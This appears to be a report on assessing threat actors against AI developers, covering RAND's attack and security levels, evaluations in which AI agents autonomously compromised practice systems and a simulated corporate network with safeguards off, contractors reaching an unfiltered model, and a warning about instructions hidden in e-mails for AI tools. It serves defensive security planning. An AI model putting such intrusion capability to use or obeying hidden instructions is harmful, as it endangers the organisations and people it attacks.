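The experts surely meant a chance close to zero when they gave a score of 1 to a hobbyist staging a military takeover. Bribery by an OC2 attacker also scores 1, but a 5 or 10 percent chance of success is plausible there. An assessor who expects many attempts should replace the 1 with an estimated probability before deciding to ignore a method.

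The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because attempts on the same company are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company has a certain weakness, and each attempt works 20 percent of the time if it does and never if it doesn't. Each attempt still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds falls from about 88 percent to about 49 percent. This is roughly what happens when a gang sends the same malicious file 20 times. Attempts are closer to independent when attackers use different methods.

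It also matters whose attempts the assessor counts. If 20 companies each face one attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one loses its weights may be 88 percent. That would worry a government, even though each company's own risk is only 10 percent.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attempts separately. For each of nine types of attack, from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage, they multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty OC2 hackers each try four times a year, with a 1 percent chance of success each time. They would succeed twice a year on average, and if each success costs $500,000, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. One OC4 operation with a 60 percent chance of taking weights worth $100 million would have an expected loss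 of $60 million, even though its expected number of successes is lower.

The first two factors are hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine experts how AI would change each factor, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because only probabilities are capped at 100 percent. Historical figures help only a little. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but an AI company would need to know how many operations a foreign service will direct at companies like itself.

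### The matching security levels

RAND paired the five attack levels with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should stop operations at the attack level with the same number.

| Level | What the system should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | A second login step; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks of moderate effort or with no particular target (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
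| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that makes weights hard to copy even for authorised staff; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a fully isolated network, except those in use by customers; eight independent layers |

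The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything that SL1 and SL2 require. RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels will "likely" stop the attacks that level is meant to stop, but makes the weaker claim that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

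Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote a separate set of requirements for algorithmic insights, using the same five definitions. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

RAND used the feasibility scores to decide at which security level each defence belongs. A defence against a method starts at the lowest level whose matching attackers score more than 1 for that method, so protection against bribery starts at SL3 and protection against planted job applicants at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in discussion with experts. The rule has the same weakness as the lowest score, because a company that meets SL3 exactly might have no specific defence against a method that gives a crime syndicate a 15 percent chance of success.

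*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that the security levels are only partly quantitative. RAND quantified the attacker's resources but not the word "likely". If "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, as it does for US intelligence analysts, and applies to each attack separately, an SL1 system could let through 20 to 45 percent of amateur attempts. RAND can hardly have intended that. The word might instead apply to all the attacks a company faces in a year, which would be a far more demanding standard. A developer that promises to meet one of these levels should say which interpretation it uses.

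### What a single scale hides

An attacker can be strong in some respects and weak in others. A large rival AI company could easily put 100 engineers and $10 million into an operation, as at OC4, but it can't lawfully intercept communications or protect its agents from prosecution. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in AI developers' safety policies. The start-up Magic is concerned about one who is even harder to place, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing power. The headcount suggests OC1 or OC2, while the time and money suggest OC3.

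Zhang proposes rating six qualities separately: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal concerns people who might misuse a published model, but it would also work for thieves and could easily describe Magic's undergraduate. However, even three grades for each quality would allow 729 combinations, too many to write a security standard for each.

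Insiders fit the scale worst. RAND says that each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it, but a resentful researcher at OC3 may know less about hacking than a lone professional at OC2. RAND also based each level's score for a method on whichever actor in that level was best at it, so the OC3 column combines abilities that perhaps no single attacker has. For example, the score for unreported software flaws could be based on a syndicate, and the score for physical access to the servers on an employee. RAND put insiders and syndicates together because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. That grouping makes sense for setting a security budget, but in a threat assessment it is better to write "OC3, insider" or "OC3, outsider".

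An operation's budget can understate a state's capabilities when the state already owns its tools. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal would have to pay that, but an intelligence service that found the flaw for an earlier operation can reuse it for almost nothing. The OC4 budget is only $100,000 per person for a year, which would barely cover salaries, so it makes sense only if the state has already paid for most of what its team uses. A victim who reconstructs an attack and concludes that it cost $8,000 shouldn't infer that the attacker was at OC2. The figures also date from 2024, and AI tools may since have reduced the number of people an operation needs.

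The experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their backgrounds may explain part of this disagreement. In the 2026 study, many conventional security specialists doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielding against leaked signals, but most people with intelligence experience considered them essential. Those with intelligence experience have probably seen attacks that the other specialists have not, but they may also be used to employers who worry less about cost. A single score for OC5 hides this range of opinions, so an owner whose decision depends on that score should ask for the full range.

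RAND also gives reasons its scores might be too low. Many of the government specialists said the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores for states mostly assume a foreign government operating in secret, so a company whose own government might seize its weights is in more danger than the scores indicate.

RAND accepted a simplified scale because companies and governments needed a common vocabulary. Developers had begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models, and such promises need security levels that outsiders can understand. General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, which RAND observed can lead to wildly different ideas of what counts as secure. RAND considered this variation acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but less acceptable when a theft could harm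 the public. It also published the definitions and scores so that readers who disagree can change them.

These are good reasons to use the scale in a safety policy or regulation, where a rough number that everyone interprets the same way is more useful than a precise description that is hard to compare with others. They are weaker reasons for a company to rely on the scale in its own threat assessment, where it can record the attacker's people, money, time and access next to the OC level.

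Finally, the scale does not rate intent. The feasibility scores allow for an attacker's reluctance to accept a method's drawbacks, which may be why military takeover scores so low even for states with armies. But they assume that the attacker wants the weights. A friendly government and a hostile one with the same resources get the same level, as they did when MITRE's method used capability alone. An owner can learn from RAND what an OC4 operation could do to the company, but has to judge separately whether anyone would mount one.

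## How AI tools change what an attacker can do

When RAND defined its levels in 2024, an attacker who lacked a skill generally had to learn it or hire someone who had it. Now the attacker can often pay by the token to use a model that has it. A capability rating therefore goes out of date even if the attacker stays the same. An attacker whom an assessor rated 1 in 2025 for lack of skill may now be able to break into more systems without having learned anything.

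AI tools help some actors much more than others, because a model can give anyone with a little money skill and knowledge, but not the access that comes with an employee's badge or an administrator's account.

### RAND's two experiments

In RAND's first experiment, people attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with security backgrounds. They had eight hours and could use the best chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

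RAND then gave the same challenges to an AI agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agent ran on two publicly available models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process stalled.

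Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That is probably right for practice systems of this kind, but the second experiment compared the agent with the earlier participants and did not test new novices using it. The researchers had to do little themselves and inferred that a novice could have done the same. The second experiment also used newer models and an agent that carries out commands itself, whereas someone with a chatbot has to understand and type them. An assessor may not care which change mattered more, since attackers can get both newer models and agents.

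The cost may be slightly understated, because one model built on progress another model had already made on the same system. An attacker could do the same at a company that only partly cleans up after a break-in. Sperisen and colleagues add that this would make attribution harder, presumably because investigators would find two intruders' traces mixed together.

### A break-in for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds whole simulated networks for the models to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the results on the hardest of these networks. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer's network more closely than most tests do. Security experts reviewed its design, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in.

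OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier network in April, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

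The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is good evidence that its success rate on this network is above 80 percent, the threshold for RAND's top feasibility score. A model with an 80 percent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7 percent of the time.

RAND's lowest level, OC1, allows one person a few days and $1,000. That budget would pay for five runs at the median cost of $168, which would take little more than three days even one after another. But an amateur could not have bought this result with $1,000 alone, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. The $168 covers only the computing, and an attacker would also need a way around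 the safeguards or an equally able model without them.

The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch it and respond. A 15-hour run would give a real team time to notice the intruder and shut it out. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

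This extra access makes the result weaker evidence about outsiders but more relevant to insiders. A contractor with a network connection and no hacking skill starts with about the same access as the models had, or better, since the contractor has a password. RAND already puts insiders at OC3, and a model could supply the hacking skill they may lack. The contractor would still have to run the model against the company's network without anyone noticing.

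The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be able to do more than the network required.

Tests on real products suggest that AI models' ability to find security flaws had improved by September but was still limited. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unreported flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on challenges Irregular had labelled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not accurately reflect how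 difficult the challenges are for a model.

### What governments have seen in the field

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November 2026, experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

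Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It described these attacks as fast, exhaustive and cheap, but said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using one of these hacking programs, so finding traces of it does little to identify an attacker.

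On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the warning named no groups and announced no arrests, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

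The British and American warnings describe the same direction of change, but neither includes a count that an assessor could use in a calculation. They deal mainly with attacks on governments and infrastructure, so an AI developer has to infer its own exposure from them. However, the FBI does warn that attackers can hide instructions in e-mails and invoices that a company's AI tools process.

In laboratory tests, the strongest models did original security research, but real attackers have mostly exploited old weaknesses. The attackers may be using weaker models than the ones AISI tested, or they may not need new methods while so many old weaknesses still work. Some may also be using new methods that nobody has detected.

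The NCSC says that the AI-driven attacks it has seen are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders' records probably overstate the share of attacks that are AI-driven. A year of logs with no sign of an attack is also better evidence than before that no amateur with an AI tool got in, at least until the tools become stealthier. But a company that caught its hired testers can't assume that it would also catch an AI-driven attack, because, as the FBI points out, periodic tests of this kind measure resilience only against attacks at human speed.

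### Which ratings to change

AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). In MITRE's terms, AI increases capability but may leave intent and targeting unchanged.

How much AI tools change an actor's overall rating depends on which factor was limiting it. Suppose the tools raise every actor's capability by two levels, but never above 4, because level 5 requires resources that no subscription provides. The last column uses MITRE's rule, which takes the higher of capability and targeting and caps it at intent.

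| Actor | Capability | Intent | Targeting | Combined level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist who defaces a website | 1 → 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Untrained person fixated on an agency | 1 → 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Person with a grudge against AI companies | 2 → 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 → 4 |
| Animal-rights group that exploits friendships | 3 → 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 → 4 |
| Criminals who recruit insiders | 3 → 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 → 3 |
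| Hostile state working through suppliers | 5 → 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 → 4 |

The combined level rises most for the person with the grudge, who was limited only by a lack of skill. The activist stays at 1 because better tools don't make defacing a website a more ambitious goal. The fixated person's combined level also stays the same, because it was already based on targeting. But that person has gone from harmless to capable of several successful attacks, and an assessor would see this change only in the separate ratings.

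AI tools can also increase the number of attempts. In the earlier invented example, 50 hackers together succeeded twice a year. If AI tools double the number of hackers, raise each one's attempts from four a year to 20, and lift the success rate from 1 to 3 percent, the hackers will succeed 100 × 20 × 0.03 = 60 times a year. That is 30 times as many successes, although no single factor grew more than fivefold.

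That total would probably be too high for any one well-run company, because attempts with the same program and model are far from independent. A company that first runs the program against itself and fixes the flaws it finds may stop most of those attempts at once.

When attacks take less effort, attackers can also change their behaviour without changing their intent. A profit-seeking gang that wouldn't have spent a month attacking a small AI company may let an AI agent spend a night on it, so the company can no longer rely on its small size for protection.

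### Whether to re-rate everyone

There is good reason to re-rate states as well as amateurs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) names three things that have limited states' cyber operations: the difficulty of predicting their effects, complicated secrecy rules and a shortage of experts. AI should ease all three, but Sulmeyer expects it to help most with the shortage of experts. A state service with too few specialists could then run a larger number of demanding operations at once, and might target companies that used to be low priorities.

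MITRE's scale would hide this change because it stops at 5. If an assessor re-rates every actor, gangs move from 3 to 4 while the strongest states stay at 5, so the gap appears to narrow even if the states have gained just as much. It would be better to leave those states' capability at 5 and raise the number of operations expected from them.

The argument against re-rating every attacker is that access, patience and human sources still set states apart. A model can't apply for a job, befriend a researcher over two years or protect an agent from prosecution. In AISI's test, the models got their first foothold by mistake, and getting one in a well-defended company may be the hard part. States are also still linked to many of the most serious cases. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical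 infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75 percent were linked to states. However, that year ended before the autumn rise, and infrastructure is the kind of target states prefer.

The reply is convincing for some attack methods and weak for others, so it makes more sense to re-rate methods than to move whole groups of actors up or down. RAND's definitions can stay as they are, but some of the feasibility scores are out of date. OC1 attackers' score of 1 for finding and using an unreported software flaw now looks too low, while their score of 1 for getting a spy hired still looks right.

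AI tools also affect which attackers the security levels protect against. A company that adopted RAND's SL1 measures in 2024 may no longer be able to stop the amateurs they were meant for, even if every measure is still in place.

### When to review a rating

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows about 1.6 times in three months and nearly six times in a year, compared with nearly three times in a year under the earlier estimate.

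Nobody knows how much longer the tasks AI can complete must become before an actor moves up one of MITRE's levels, so the review interval is a matter of judgement. Every three months seems reasonable for capability ratings and for scores that depend on software skill. Once a year is probably enough for intent, targeting and methods such as bribery, unless an event prompts an earlier review. National assessments come out too rarely to base the interval on them. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028, appeared 18 months after the one that looked ahead to 2027. At AISI's faster rate, task length would increase fourteenfold in that time.

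Some events should prompt a review straight away:

- **A developer or government tester announces a new level of ability.** OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI has put GPT-6.2 Astra in that category. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.
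- **A model that anyone can download catches up with a restricted one.** The developer's safeguards then no longer hold back the weakest actors. In 2025, AISI found open models 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability, and the gap has since narrowed. At the old pace, GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would be freely available between May and September 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the latest jumps so quickly, but an owner could put a review in the calendar for May.
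- **A new attack tool spreads.** ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a report that attackers misused one security-testing program within weeks of its release in July. The program disappeared from its main download site on 8 October, but of 8,427 exposed control pages that researchers counted by late November, 7,596 first appeared after that date. Some of these belong to legitimate testers.
- **A government reports attacks on similar organisations.** Such a report justifies a review but may come late. The NCSC announced in late November a rise that had started in September.
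- **The system itself changes.** If a company finishes training a much better model or lets its agent make payments, intent and targeting need another look even if nobody's tools have improved.

The assessor should note next to each capability rating which tools it assumes, for example "3, using open models available in December 2026". The next reviewer can then check whether better tools have become available without reconstructing the original reasoning.

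## Choosing which actors to defend against

Once the ratings are up to date, the owner has to decide which actors to defend against. No organisation can afford to protect everything from everyone, so every organisation's security budget leaves it exposed to some attackers, even if nobody has written down which ones.

### Turning ratings into a decision

An actor is in scope if the system's owner intends the defences to stop it, and out of scope if the owner accepts that a serious attempt would probably succeed. Defining scope by operation is clearer, because one actor can mount very different operations. A company might plan to stop a foreign intelligence service's mass phishing, but not a year-long operation by the same service against that company alone.

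The combined threat level is a poor guide to which defenses to fund first, because it leaves out the harm an attack would do and the cost of preventing it. For example, if requiring two people to approve large downloads costs almost nothing and stops an insider rated 2, the owner should introduce that rule before considering an isolated building to keep out a spy rated 4.

An owner may choose not to defend against an actor because the actor has little to gain, because the loss would be bearable, or because the defences cost too much. An actor excluded because of cost may still pose a very large risk, so the owner should record the reason for each exclusion.

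A company that chooses not to defend against an actor does not always have to accept the whole risk. NIST lists five responses to risk: accept, avoid, mitigate, share and transfer. A company can avoid some risk by deleting data it doesn't need, and transfer some by buying insurance, which can pay for lawyers and new servers but can't make a leaked medical record private again.

Someone also has to accept the remaining risk. The head of security can estimate it but usually can't cancel a product or double a budget, so someone more senior should make the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body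 that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems already create similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it, which makes it harder for the two executives to use competitors' behavior to justify a risk.

### What developers and the EU have put in writing

Anthropic has published an unusually explicit list of the attackers it does and doesn't plan for. The list belongs to ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, the stronger of the two sets of safeguards that the company described in its February 2026 risk report. There, Anthropic divided attackers on its model weights as follows:

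| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Criminal hacking groups | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or recruited insiders |
| Politically motivated hackers | About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can exploit unreported software flaws |
| Corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders |
| Unsophisticated insiders | |

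"Sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access. An insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no hacking skill could therefore be out of scope.

In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders, which had explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they hardly affected the level of risk.

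That reasoning makes sense for weapons made by amateurs, but less so for other harms, because a single employee can sell the weights to a rival or a state.

People close to a developer can also reach an unguarded model without stealing it or using a jailbreak. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a digital key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights. A company that rated insiders only on their ability to steal weights would have overlooked these contractors.

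Anthropic's explanation for excluding states has also changed. In its October 2024 policy, it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these actors' ability to do harm. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them would require more security investment than it had made so far. The excluded actors are much the same, but only the first explanation implies that a theft by a state would matter little.

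The current version of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading states. This recommendation covers AI systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For systems that automate research, Anthropic also wants protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

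Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. For the weapons threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more potential uses. For automated research, it plans experimental security projects and complete logs of its AI development. It adds that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. An enforceable agreement could therefore reduce the number of actors a company must defend against.

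In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Readers can infer the intended attackers from RAND's definitions. Google DeepMind recommends these levels for the whole field, arguing that some protections are worth much less to society if only one developer adopts them.

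The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a "High" standard of security for models with dangerous capabilities. It describes this standard mainly by types of controls, such as access limits and constant monitoring, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. That version did not yet set a security standard for the "Critical" category, where OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability.

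The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their protections are meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other actors the developer expects. The goal must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later.

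The code leaves the choice of other actors to the developer, but the protections must keep the risk from theft and unauthorised access acceptable. A regulator could therefore object to a goal that is too modest. It is less clear whether covering only insiders who have no route to the weights would be enough. The code also exempts a model from these security duties if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little that isn't already public.

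### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper's sources for the level were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 can be expected to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the level describes the companies, not their individual models.

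The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since researched how well the two companies protect themselves, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". It also quoted Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who saw a mismatch between the dangers the companies describe and what they spend on security.

Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

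Anthropic's own documents support the rating, however. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, but Anthropic excludes every insider who can get access to systems that process the weights. A reviewer could conclude from this alone that the company falls short of a full SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic also acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and said that no leading developer met the bar. Its objection about access therefore casts more doubt on the details than on the overall result. Outsiders have no comparable list to check for OpenAI, so its rating depends on the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement.

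The reviews describe the companies' defences and give no indication that any state has stolen the companies' weights. But they make the lack of reported thefts weaker evidence that the defences have worked.

### Whether private companies should plan for top state attacks

One reason to plan for state attackers is that they already seem interested. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about such threats, who says big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, so companies can evidently prepare for spies even when their written standards exclude them.

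The information a spy could steal is also becoming more valuable. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A foreign intelligence service might want those discoveries more than any model, and it could steal them from a researcher's notes without accessing the model weights.

The main drawback of stronger security is slower work. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Researchers who can't freely share results or install software will probably make fewer discoveries, and a company that falls behind may lose customers and staff to less careful rivals.

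Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and its ability to do safety research. This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against better security, which a company can introduce while it keeps working. But competition does limit what one company can achieve for the public.

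Suppose five developers have equally useful models, and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent. If one developer cuts its risk to 10 percent, the state's chance of getting at least one model only falls to about 94 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 41 percent.

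A company also has too little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Suppose stronger security costs $200 million a year, including delays, and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent. The company recovers that cost only if a theft would cost it more than $2 billion. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion, the company would sensibly refuse, although the protection would prevent an expected $600 million of total harm a year.

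Both calculations support having rules that apply to every leading developer instead of relying on one company's conscience. Neuberger wants the companies to be required to do more, and Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. Leaving the whole job to companies would be unreasonable, because a private company can't vet staff against secret files or threaten a foreign government with retaliation.

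The strongest objection to defending a model against foreign intelligence services is that the protection may not last. If a model that anyone can download catches up with the protected one within months, keeping a service out only delays its access to similar capabilities. A delay of several months may still be valuable if it gives defenders time to fix the software flaws that the model can find. The delay is much less valuable if the protected model is already close to those anyone can download.

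It therefore seems right for a leading developer to aim to defend against top state operations and to start building the defences that take longest, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. Until those are ready, it should say plainly that such an attack would probably succeed. Most companies that use AI have far less that a state would want and can reasonably leave these operations out of scope.

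### A company that sells a model trained on patient records

Suppose a company downloads a published model, trains it further on 400,000 patient records from a dozen hospitals, and sells clinics access to the result. The company and the evidence about it are invented.

The original weights are public, but the adapted weights are the company's main product and may reveal patients' details. The company also holds the patient records and the questions that clinics send, which describe new patients. Finally, it has to keep the service running because doctors rely on it.

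Five main types of actor could gain from these assets. Resellers could offer cheap access to people the company would refuse as customers. A ransomware group could lock the systems and threaten to publish the records. A disgruntled engineer could leak the records. A competitor could copy the model by collecting its answers. A state intelligence service could look for the medical secrets of particular people.

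Next, the company collects evidence:

| Candidate | What the company knows |
|---|---|
| Resellers | A seller on a forum offers logins at half price, and one that the company bought as a test worked |
| Ransomware group | Two similar firms told a sharing group about break-ins this year |
| Disgruntled engineer | An engineer who was passed over for promotion can copy every record, but the logs show no copying |
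| Copying competitor | Sixty accounts have asked thousands of similar diagnostic questions |
| State service | The logs show nothing, but staff missed eight of ten quiet break-ins by hired testers |

Real cases make some of these threats more credible. In February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals, and exposed the data of roughly 190 million people. In August 2026, an open letter with more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

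The company then tries to attribute the sixty accounts. They could belong to a competitor, or to a reseller with many clients. The accounts ask only about diagnosis, so the company judges that they probably belong to a competitor. Its confidence is low because it has no payment records or names that point to a particular firm.

### How the top priority changes

The company now rates each actor on capability (C), intent (I) and targeting (T), and compares two of MITRE's rules:

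| Actor | C | I | T | Highest rating | min(max(C, T), I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ransomware group | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Disgruntled engineer | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Copying competitor | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| State service | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The engineer rates 4 for capability because of their access, but 2 for intent because their anger has so far led only to complaints. The state service could break in, but the company knows of no reason it would target these clinics' patients. The ransomware group rates 4 for intent because it would stop the company's critical work to get paid.

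If the company takes the highest rating, the state service becomes its top priority. Serious protection against such a service might require an isolated network, which would make it very hard to sell online access to clinics. If the company uses the formula instead, the state service drops to joint last, and the ransomware group and the competitor share first place.

The company can break the tie between the competitor and the ransomware group by comparing the harm each could do. A competitor that copies the model takes sales from the company. The company should defend against the ransomware group first, because it could interrupt care at every clinic and publish patients' records.

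The company should choose its rule before it sees the results, but it can also look for evidence that would change them. With the formula, a few discoveries would have these effects:

| Discovery | Rating that changes | Combined level |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the records belong to soldiers or officials | State's intent, 2 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| The ransomware group gets much better AI tools | Group's capability, 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
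| The engineer copies records to a private drive | Engineer's intent, 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| The sixty accounts belong to a reseller | Competitor's targeting, 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 |

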